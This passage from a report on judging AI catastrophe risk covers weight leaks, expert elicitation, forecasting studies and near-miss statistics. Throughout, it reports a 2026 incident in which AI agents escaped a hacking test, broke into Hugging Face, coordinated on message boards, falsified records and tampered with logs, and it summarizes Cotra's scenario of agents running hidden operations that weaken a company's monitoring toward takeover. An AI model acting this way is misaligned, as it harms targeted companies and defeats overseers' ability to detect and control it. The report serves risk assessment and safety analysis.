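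The formula's most serious omission is the help that stolen weights give to someone building a stronger model. A rival developer could study the model's internal workings, start its own training from the weights, or have the model write training material. The effects could last much longer than the stolen model's own advantage, so they need a separate estimate. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the theft lets a rival publish a more dangerous model two months early, and that this model raises the yearly risk by 0.6%. The theft then adds another

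0.2 × 0.6% × 2/12 = 0.02%,

which is almost half of the first result. These numbers are also invented.

Some rivals already get part of this benefit through distillation, training their own models on another model's answers instead of stealing its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six companies based in China used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Stolen weights would add less for such a company than for one with no access to the model, but would still let it run and modify the original.

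### Leaks and unauthorized access since 2023

Meta gave researchers access to its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and copies soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In a letter that June (US Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how it had assessed the risk. They feared that people would use the model for spam, fraud and malware. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes their warning that such models "will always be available to bad actors" once they are public.

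The senators were right that Meta could not take the model back. The leak has not led to any known catastrophe, but this is mainly evidence about LLaMA, which was too weak to help much with one. In the formula, the yearly risk of catastrophe was about the same with the model as without it. According to Hey SoCal's *Senators voice concerns over Meta’s AI language model LLaMA*, the letter already cited smaller harms, in which people had used LLaMA to create profiles on the dating app Tinder.

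In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared on the message board 4chan under the name Miqu. VentureBeat reports that some people suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2.

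Those details greatly lower the estimate of how much risk the leak added, but not to zero. The Decoder reports that users found Miqu equaled or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most early tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher. For a short time, it may have been one of the best models anyone could download. The lack of a known catastrophe is again better evidence of what models could do at the time than of whether leaks are safe. The case also shows that a developer's own security is not enough if it gives customers copies of the model.

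In the best-known case of 2026, people gained access to a model but not a copy of its weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had taken from another company to guess where the model was. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

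The absence of harm could be much more informative here than after a theft of weights. The model was still running on computers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so they could check what the group said against any records of its requests and could cut off its access. If the group had copied the weights, nobody outside it would have had such records.

Insiders can also take material that helps others build models. SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents about Google's AI infrastructure. This was not a weight leak. Any harm from it would be hard to observe, because if the documents helped a competitor train a model a few months sooner, that would look like ordinary progress.

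No developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that none took place, because a careful thief would try to leave no trace, and a developer that discovered a harmless theft might not be required to report it.

After a known theft, how much a quiet period shows depends on who might hold the file. Suppose again that there is a 0.3 chance that a capable misuser has it. If the likely holders are criminals who would use it at once, investigators might have a 70% chance of seeing some sign within two months. If no capable misuser has it, they might still see a misleading sign 5% of the time. After two months without any sign, the chance that a capable misuser has it falls to about 12%:

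(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12.

With four months of advantage left, the formula gives a remaining added risk of about 0.012%. But if the likely holder is a foreign intelligence service that investigators would notice only 5% of the time, the silence is very weak evidence and the chance stays at about 0.3. The remaining added risk is then about 0.03%, which is lower than the original 0.045% almost entirely because two months of the advantage have passed.

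## Asking experts for a judgment

The event tree for a breakout and the formula for a weight leak both contain terms that nobody can measure, so an assessor has to get estimates of them from people. *Expert Elicitation*, an article on validating experts' judgments, uses the term for formal procedures that obtain and combine these judgments, and explains that they are needed when existing data and models cannot provide the information.

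When only one branch of the tree lacks data, experts should estimate just that branch, because asking them for the total would waste the evidence on the others. In the July tree, for example, records from the incident help to estimate whether anyone would detect the agents in time, but there was no direct evidence on whether the outcome would be catastrophic. If experts disagree about the tree itself, perhaps because some fear a path it omits, the assessor needs each expert's overall estimate and a list of the paths that expert had in mind.

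Experts can also check a finished model. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI capabilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave similar medians, though all their forecasts were highly uncertain. Such agreement is more convincing if the reviewers wrote down their own numbers before seeing the model's.

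### A structured elicitation

The assessor starts with a question precise enough for somebody to settle later, such as "What is the chance that an incident caused by AI agents kills at least 1,000 people between August 1, 2026 and July 31, 2028?" A question like "Was the breakout dangerous?" is too vague for that.

Such questions are hard to write. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about warning signs of AI catastrophe for *Conditional Trees*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and had a separate team turn the answers into questions. The team looked for cases in which each draft question would give a misleading yes or no. It turned the worry that AI systems might strip people of basic freedoms into a list of thresholds, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

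Next, every expert gets the same evidence file. For the Hugging Face attack, it would contain the two August reports, the timeline, the later tests of related models, and the best arguments for both interpretations of the escapes. It should also list which claims outsiders have checked. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope, so an expert who treats each report as confirmation of the other will be too confident.

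Each expert then answers alone, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't sway the others. In a common four-step format, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in that range. Hemming and coauthors use this format in the IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) protocol.

The experts see one another's answers, ideally without names, and discuss why the answers differ. The discussion is meant to uncover misread questions and facts that only some of them know, and they don't have to agree. For example, an expert who gave agents a 1% chance of securing durable resources might raise that estimate after learning that responders removed 22 administrator accounts from OpenAI's systems. Everyone then gives a second estimate in private, so they can change their minds without admitting it in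 front of colleagues, and the assessor combines the results.

### Weighting experts by their record

The simplest way to combine experts' estimates is to weight them equally. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the assessor knows but the experts do not. According to Research Outreach, these questions come from the experts' own field and often use official data that is not yet public.

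Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe its two scores, one for calibration and one for information. In the usual version, an expert gives three values for each question: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth will fall into the four resulting intervals about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With *n* questions, expected shares *p* and observed shares *s*, the calibration score is

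P(χ² > 2*n* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)),

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Here are two invented experts who each answered 20 questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 8 | 6 |
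| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.97 | 0.0009 |

Expert B's ranges should have missed about two answers but missed nine, a typical pattern of overconfidence. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well by answering "between zero and a billion" every time. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, expert B's weight would be zero.

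In 32 of 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and 2015, weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally. The test favored performance weights because it used the same questions to set the weights and to evaluate the result. The method did less well on questions that were not used to set the weights.

Assessors can ask experts many calibration questions about AI. For example, before UK AISI published its follow-up in October, an assessor could have asked how often Mythos 5 would try to deliver malicious code in the simulated challenges. An expert who does well on such questions probably understands how agents behave, so their estimates deserve extra weight on the branches about escape and detection.

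The final branch is different because no comparable catastrophe has occurred. Suppose one expert gives each of 1,000 independent events a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster, and another gives each a 1 in a million chance. The first expert's estimate implies about a 90% chance of no disasters, and the second's implies 99.9%. A record with no disasters therefore barely helps show which expert is more accurate, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. For this branch, it is more honest to weight the experts equally and show the full range of their answers. According to Research Outreach, the purpose of structured judgment is to "quantify uncertainty, not to remove it from the decision process".

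### Asking for a change instead of a level

Experts disagree widely about the level of catastrophic risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a collaboration among 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. When estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, replacing one panel member could change the average more than any near miss would.

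To judge one event, an assessor should ask each expert for a current estimate of the chance of catastrophe and a second estimate to compare it with. If the second question is "What would the chance be if the event had not happened?", the comparison measures how far the event raised risk. Asking "What did you think the chance was the day before you heard?" instead measures how much the event revealed. Suppose an expert's current estimate is 1%, and the expert answers 1% to the first of these questions and 0.5% to the second. By these estimates, the event did not raise the risk but revealed that it was twice as large as the expert had thought.

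The second question relies on memory, and people tend to recall their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they were. It is better to ask beforehand, "If agents break out of a test and attack another company, what will your estimate be then?" The answer is a conditional forecast, which can also be checked for consistency, because the chance of the event multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given the event cannot exceed the overall chance of catastrophe. Someone who gives the event a 50% chance and catastrophe a 1% chance cannot also say that the event would raise the chance of catastrophe to 3%, since half of 3% is more than 1%. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often broke this rule at first.

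### Which events would move forecasters

McCaslin and colleagues used conditional forecasts to find out which observable events would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions. After a quick screening, eight superforecasters and 11 experts worked through the most promising questions, with only four to six experts on each. The superforecasters' initial estimates of extinction risk averaged 0.25%, and the experts' averaged 16.8%. The table shows the average factor by which each of five events would multiply a person's estimate.

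| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI systems unintentionally kill over a million people and the global response does not noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | 23.2 | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2030, developers or experts conclude after a costly incident that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively | 3.2 | 1.1 |
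| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power, for instance by hoarding resources or hacking | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, experts find alignment very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 1.3 | 4.2 |

Some of these averages are fragile. The average of 13.4 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven averaged a factor of about 1, meaning no change.

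The experts' smaller factors can still mean larger changes in their estimates. For the power-seeking event, a factor of 1.4 raises the experts' estimate by nearly 7 percentage points, while a factor of 2.4 raises the superforecasters' estimate by about a third of a point. The experts also have less room to multiply, because a starting estimate of 16.8% would pass 100% if multiplied by six.

The study also measured each question's value of information, which is the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average, given how likely the event is. This was about 1% in both groups for the deceptive incident. For the power-seeking event, it was 1.6% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, so neither group expected even this warning to resolve the disagreement.

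The July breakout resembles both events. Agents hacked another company and falsified records, and OpenAI restricted access to the model. It is debatable whether the breakout meets the full criteria, but if it does, these forecasters said in 2023 roughly how much it should change their forecasts. Asking them again would show whether their forecasts changed by that much.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and that most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of two years or less. Between their own surveys, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk within a year, and the other five in the later survey did not change theirs.

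### Forecasts of AI and epidemics

FRI applied the same approach to a nearer and more concrete danger in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several stated abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

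*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a newer study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, tested how forecasters respond to a real result. It surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a randomized trial run by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had AI models from mid-2025.

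| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so AI had given them no detectable help. The virologists were the worst at predicting this, even though they knew the laboratory work best. However, the groups of forecasters were small, and the comparison between them is noisy.

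Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Although most had been badly wrong about the trial, nearly half did not change their estimate. Their estimates of outbreaks evidently depend largely on other things, such as how many people want to cause one.

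When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk. An assessor who assumed that risk rises in proportion to a test score would have overstated the increase.

The study also gives a rough idea of what performance weighting would do. The 15 people who best predicted the trial's result had a median outbreak estimate of 0.18% before they learned that result, close to the whole group's 0.3%. None of the 15 was a virologist. The second round of answers covered a much narrower range than the first, but by then the forecasters had seen the trial's result and one another's numbers, and people can converge on a wrong answer.

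### How the combination rule decides the verdict

In an invented example, five experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe before and after a breakout.

| Expert | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 3 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 20% | 21% | 1.05 |

Suppose a rule defines a material increase in risk as a rise of at least 50%. Whether the breakout qualifies depends on how the assessor combines the experts' answers.

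| Method | Before | After | Ratio | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the estimates | 5.22% | 5.74% | 1.10 | No |
| Median of the estimates | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the estimates | 0.63% | 0.82% | 1.30 | No |
| Median of the five ratios | | | 1.2 | No |
| Majority vote | | | Two of five see a rise of half or more | No |

If the rule instead required a rise of half a percentage point, the mean would also qualify, because it rose by 0.52 points. Weighting the experts differently can also reverse the result. If only experts 2 and 3 passed Cooke's cut-off and counted equally, the combined estimate would rise from 0.55% to 0.85%, a ratio of 1.55.

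More than one of these methods can be defended. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct overall probability. But expert 5's answer makes up 77% of the starting mean, so a rise that matters a great deal to experts 2 and 3 barely changes it. The median ratio is a better summary of how far a typical expert moved, though it hides the size of each rise: one expert's ratio of 1.05 is a rise of a full percentage point, while another's ratio of 2 is a rise of only a tenth of a point. An assessor should fix the method and the threshold before seeing any answers, and publish all five pairs so that readers can try another rule.

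### Public verdicts on the Hugging Face attack

Most expert opinion on the July breakout came without this structure. For example, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating by AI models known six months earlier, the attack seemed "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra presented this as a personal view, not that of METR or the other investigators.

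The figure measures distance along a path, not probability, so an event can be halfway to a disaster that is still very unlikely to happen. Cotra described the rest of the path in an explanation added on August 30. Another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden, lasting operation running inside an AI company. Cotra expects frontier agents to be capable of that within about six months. They could then draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, and might end up controlling its AI development as staff handed over more of the work.

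Researchers could ask experts how likely it is that, by the end of February 2027, a developer finds agents that have kept a hidden operation running for at least a month. They could also ask how likely such an operation is to lead to a takeover. An expert could agree with Cotra on the first question and put the second probability at 1 in 10,000.

Cotra's account is also useful because it records how the investigation changed Cotra's mind. Cotra had assumed that a few agents escaped separately and went looking for answer keys, and had not expected the large teams, the message boards, the sacrifices for other agents or the tampering with logs. An incident that surprised a specialist in how AI could escape human control probably taught less specialized people something too.

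The computer scientist Cal Newport came to nearly the opposite conclusion, writing in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that "Nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened". In his view, the agents did what a hacking test is designed to make them do, and the fault was OpenAI's carelessness. He cited a *Financial Times* report that the company had received warnings about its methods and that its staff were unsurprised.

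About two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Newport described a system that went to steal stored solutions. The August reports superseded that description. Newport's argument from carelessness has held up better, since OpenAI received a monitoring alert in June and did not act on it. But a lack of surprise is weak reassurance, because if OpenAI's staff expected a breakout, the event would not have changed their estimate of the risk much, and that estimate could already have been high.

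Later commentators also disagreed. The economist Joshua Gans had favored waiting for evidence of harm before slowing AI down, but after reading the investigators' report, he wrote in *It's worse* (2026) that the time to act on such evidence seemed to have come. Two months later, Higgins argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that the agents were simply not properly restricted and that commentators had accepted the industry's story too readily.

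| | Compared the attack with | Period | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Cheating known six months earlier | About six months for the next step | None |
| Newport | What hacking tests are built to do | None | None |
| Gans | The evidence Gans had been waiting for | None | None |
| Higgins | The alarmed claims made in July | None | None |

These four people may disagree less than it seems, because they used different baselines. Nobody can tell, since none of them gave a probability before or after the event.

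### Who the experts are

The choice of experts can affect the mean estimate more than what they learn. In the invented panel, leaving out expert 5 would cut the starting mean from 5.22% to 1.53%, a change seven times as large as the one the breakout caused.

Whoever appoints a panel has a good deal of influence over its answer. McCaslin and colleagues found their experts through their funder's recommendations and their own contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction from AI above 10% and only one put it below 1%, while the median expert in an earlier and larger forecasting tournament said 3%. The researchers added three superforecasters with low estimates to balance the interviews. But in the surveys that followed, all the worried participants were experts and all the skeptics were superforecasters, so the researchers could not tell whether the two groups differed because of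 their knowledge, their forecasting skill or the way they were chosen.

Ties to AI companies are hard to avoid, because the people who know most about an incident often work for the developer or depend on it for access. Even the unpaid investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises and within a scope OpenAI had agreed to. Such ties can push risk estimates up as well as down. An expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* points out that AI companies benefit from making their models look powerful, as well as from looking careful about the dangers. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

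Independent experts also have ties. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the study by McCaslin and colleagues. Cotra used to lead Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety program, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Neither tie is evidence of bias, but a panel whose members all have ties to one funder is less independent than its size suggests. An assessor should publish each member's employers, funders and shareholdings, and check whether the result changes without the members who have a particular tie.

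Even impartial experts are poor at judging very small probabilities. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and their answers can depend on how the question is asked. When researchers asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction, the median answer was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. Specialists are probably less erratic, but in Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the first-round outbreak estimates still ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

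It helps to give experts a scale of familiar risks for comparison, and to ask how many of 100,000 similar events would end in catastrophe rather than for a percentage with several zeros. Breaking the question into branches helps more. Most people can sensibly judge whether a hidden account would survive a cleanup one time in ten or one time in two, and the assessor can then multiply the probabilities.

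## What a near miss says about the next one

After each breakout, the analyst has to revise the probabilities used for the previous one, and it isn't obvious in which direction. A near miss is evidence that dangerous events start more often than estimated, but also that the barrier that stopped this one is more reliable than estimated. Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh discussed this ambiguity in *The analysis of accident precursors and near misses* (1990). Bayesian statistics offers a way to resolve it. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and adjusts it as evidence comes in.

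### One event, two estimates

Suppose a company wants to know how many breakouts will get past its monitoring team each year. It doesn't know how many will start in a year or the chance that the team will fail to stop one. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The company uses a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 2, which has a mean of 0.5, for the yearly number of breakouts. This is roughly what it would believe after seeing one breakout in two years. It uses a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, which has a mean of 0.1, for the chance of failure. This is roughly what it would believe after one failure in ten trials. If the two unknowns are independent, the company expects 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 accidents a year.

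In the next six months, one breakout starts and the team stops it. The company adds the new event and the new half-year to the first estimate, and the new success to the second:

breakouts: (1 + 1) / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 a year

chance of failure: 1 / (1 + 9 + 1) ≈ 0.091

accidents: 0.8 × 0.091 ≈ 0.073 a year.

The expected number of accidents has gone up by almost half, although the team did its job.

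A second company also expects 0.5 breakouts a year, but its estimate rests on the equivalent of 50 breakouts in 100 years (shape 50, rate 100). One more breakout hardly changes that estimate, which becomes 51 / 100.5, or about 0.507. The team gets as much credit as before, so expected accidents fall to about 0.046 a year. The table compares the two companies, which both started at 0.05 expected accidents a year.

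| What happens in the half-year | Poorly known number of breakouts | Well-known number of breakouts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| One breakout, which the team stops | 0.073 | 0.046 |
| One breakout, which the team fails to stop | 0.145 | 0.092 |

Whether a stopped breakout raises or lowers the expected number of accidents depends on what was uncertain beforehand. With these figures for the team, it lowers the number once the company's experience amounts to about seven breakouts in 14 years. If the estimate of 0.1 for the team had rested on the equivalent of one trial instead of ten, a single success would have halved it, and even the first company's expected accidents would have fallen, to 0.04. AI developers often know little about either number, so they have to write down both estimates before they can tell whether a harmless breakout should alarm or reassure them.

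It takes a long run of successes to bring the estimate back down. If the first company had a breakout every six months and the team stopped them all, its estimate would peak at 0.089 after the fourth and would not return to 0.05 until the 26th, 13 years after the start. This assumes the same team faces the same kind of agent throughout, but developers replace their models far more often than every 13 years.

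Later research extends the method. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, used simulations to compare several formulas for estimating accident rates from near misses. Such formulas help most when accidents are scarce. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which gives each site its own rate but assumes that the rates are similar. The estimate for a site with two near misses can therefore draw on other sites' records. AI developers could use the same approach if they shared their near-miss records.

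The example also treats every breakout as an equally hard test of the team. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) points out that a safety system's chance of failing generally differs between normal and accident conditions, so an analyst needs a starting estimate that links the two. Suppose the team is equally likely to be good or poor. A good team misses 2% of clumsy agents and 10% of determined ones, while a poor team misses 20% and 60%. The chance of missing a determined agent is 35% before any breakout and still about 32% after the team stops one clumsy agent.

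A count of breakouts also leaves out any new route the agents found. *Accident precursors, near misses, and warning signs* (Saleh, Saltmarsh and colleagues, 2013) lists finding overlooked accident sequences as one benefit of studying precursors.

### When the barrier deserves no credit

The calculation counts the event as a success for the monitoring team, so the assessor has to know that the team actually stopped it. The next table keeps the first company's new figure of 0.8 breakouts a year and changes only the reason no harm followed.

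| Why no harm followed | Chance that the team fails next time | Breakouts a year that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The team stopped the agents | 0.091 | 0.073 |
| The agents gave up before the team had anything to detect | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| The team missed them, and an unrelated crash ended the run | 0.182 | 0.145 |

The lucky crash reflects just as badly on the team as an accident would. An assessor who can't tell which explanation is right can average their figures. If the explanations in the first and last rows are equally likely, the average is about 0.109.

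This is why it matters whether a deliberate limit or a chance fault stopped so many of OpenAI's agents at once on July 12.

When a third party prevents the harm, the credit belongs to that party. Hugging Face locked the agents out, so the attack is evidence that Hugging Face's defenses can work and that OpenAI's did not. The next target may have weaker defenses. Similarly, someone who worked on the targeted project rejected the malicious code from the UK AI Security Institute's test, and the institute can't count on every project having such a careful reviewer.

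A failed safeguard can still get partial credit if staff might have restored it in time. In the American nuclear precursor program, analysts score a failure that occurred by the likelihood that staff would not have recovered from it, according to *An interpretation of accident precursor data*. Similarly, a monitor that was down for an hour while an engineer was restarting it is a smaller failure than one that nobody knew was down.

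### Why near misses reassure people

Few people do this arithmetic after a near miss, and experiments suggest that people usually feel safer afterward. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Each participant read that the mission had succeeded, had failed, or had escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

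In a second set of studies, people chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed both groups data on failures and gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People with the near-miss information were more likely to take the risk.

That could in principle be sensible, since a careful estimate of the risk can fall after an event is stopped. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggested that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. An assessor should therefore be wary of a manager who accepts the official estimate but acts as if the danger had passed.

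*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier on Security, 2015) summarizes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. A column published by AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, describes the researchers' distinction between "resilient" near misses, in which good work prevented the accident, and "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. The same event can often fit both descriptions. "Hugging Face caught the agents" and "the agents were inside for more than two days" are both true of the July attack, and a report that includes only the first will probably lead readers to underestimate the danger.

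Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, links risky choices after near misses to neglect of base rates, or giving too little weight to how often such things go wrong in general. Focusing on the details of the particular case makes this worse, so a vivid incident report that omits the overall failure rate may do some harm.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

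People also judge decisions by their results, which is called outcome bias. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students read one version in which the operation succeeded and another in which the man died. Both versions gave the same odds, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings.

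| Decision | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 |

Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. In the rest, they rated both the same, often because they remembered their earlier answer.

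Twenty students is a small sample, but the result has been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery cases with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The gap between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. It was still about 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

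Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey explain that if a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result suggests the risk was visible beforehand, and this matters most when the decision maker has a motive to mislead. Outsiders judging an AI company are often in that position. But once they have the logs, the result adds little to their evidence about the decision.

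OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of June 27. That decision would have been just as good or bad if the agents had never found a working Hugging Face password, but hardly anyone would have asked about it. A company can reduce outcome bias by giving reviewers a file that ends at the moment of decision and telling them what happened only after they have written down their judgment.

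### The space shuttle

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In the cold weather, rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. According to Vice, the presidential commission that investigated found that NASA managers had known as early as 1977 that the seals performed poorly at low temperatures. Engineers had also found damaged seals after earlier launches, but the damage had never been severe enough to cause a catastrophe.

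Before the launch, engineers and managers had argued about whether cold made seal damage more likely. They looked only at the flights with damaged seals, and the pattern seemed unclear because those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission added the flights without damage. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Comparing the near misses with uneventful flights revealed a pattern that the near misses alone could not show.

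NASA also drew comfort from how the seals had survived. On one flight, gas had burned into a seal to one-third of its radius. Since a test seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, NASA said there was a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that the design did not allow for any burning, so the damage showed that engineers did not understand what was happening in the joint. A tally of passes and failures counts a burned seal that holds as a pass, so an assessor should also record how much of the barrier was left.

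Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the shuttle Columbia and made a hole in its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, 2003, killing another seven people. Investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA had originally treated foam loss as a threat to the spacecraft, but after so many safe landings it came to see it mainly as a maintenance problem.

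The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch Challenger, called this process the normalization of deviance. People accept a small departure from the rules because nothing bad follows, and that departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. OpenAI's staff had known about the agents' message board for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that familiarity may have made it easier to ignore.

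The seals and the foam stand out now because accidents followed, but a shuttle had a vast number of parts and produced many anomalies, most of them harmless. The AIHA column similarly notes that near misses look like false alarms to most people until something bad happens. An organization can't stop work for every anomaly, but it can decide in advance how much damage or how many repeats would make it stop, and require a written reason from anyone who later wants to relax that limit. NASA's engineers could have noticed that the limit had moved before any accident happened.

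### What survivors cannot see

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to study them, which limits what we can learn from a clean record. Suppose that in one world, one dangerous event starts each year on average, and the barrier almost never fails. In another, two start each year on average, and the barrier fails half the time, killing everyone. Survivors in either world will have seen an average of one event a year, and the barrier will have stopped every one. Only about 1 in 22,000 worlds of the second kind would last ten years, but their survivors' records would look the same as those in the first.

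Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some think survivors learn nothing about the barrier from its perfect record, because they could not have observed any other. Others think survival is still evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and survives because every shot misses. The prisoner has good reason to suspect the shooters meant to miss, even though a dead prisoner could not have wondered about it. If Leslie's reasoning applies here, survivors should think they probably live in the first world.

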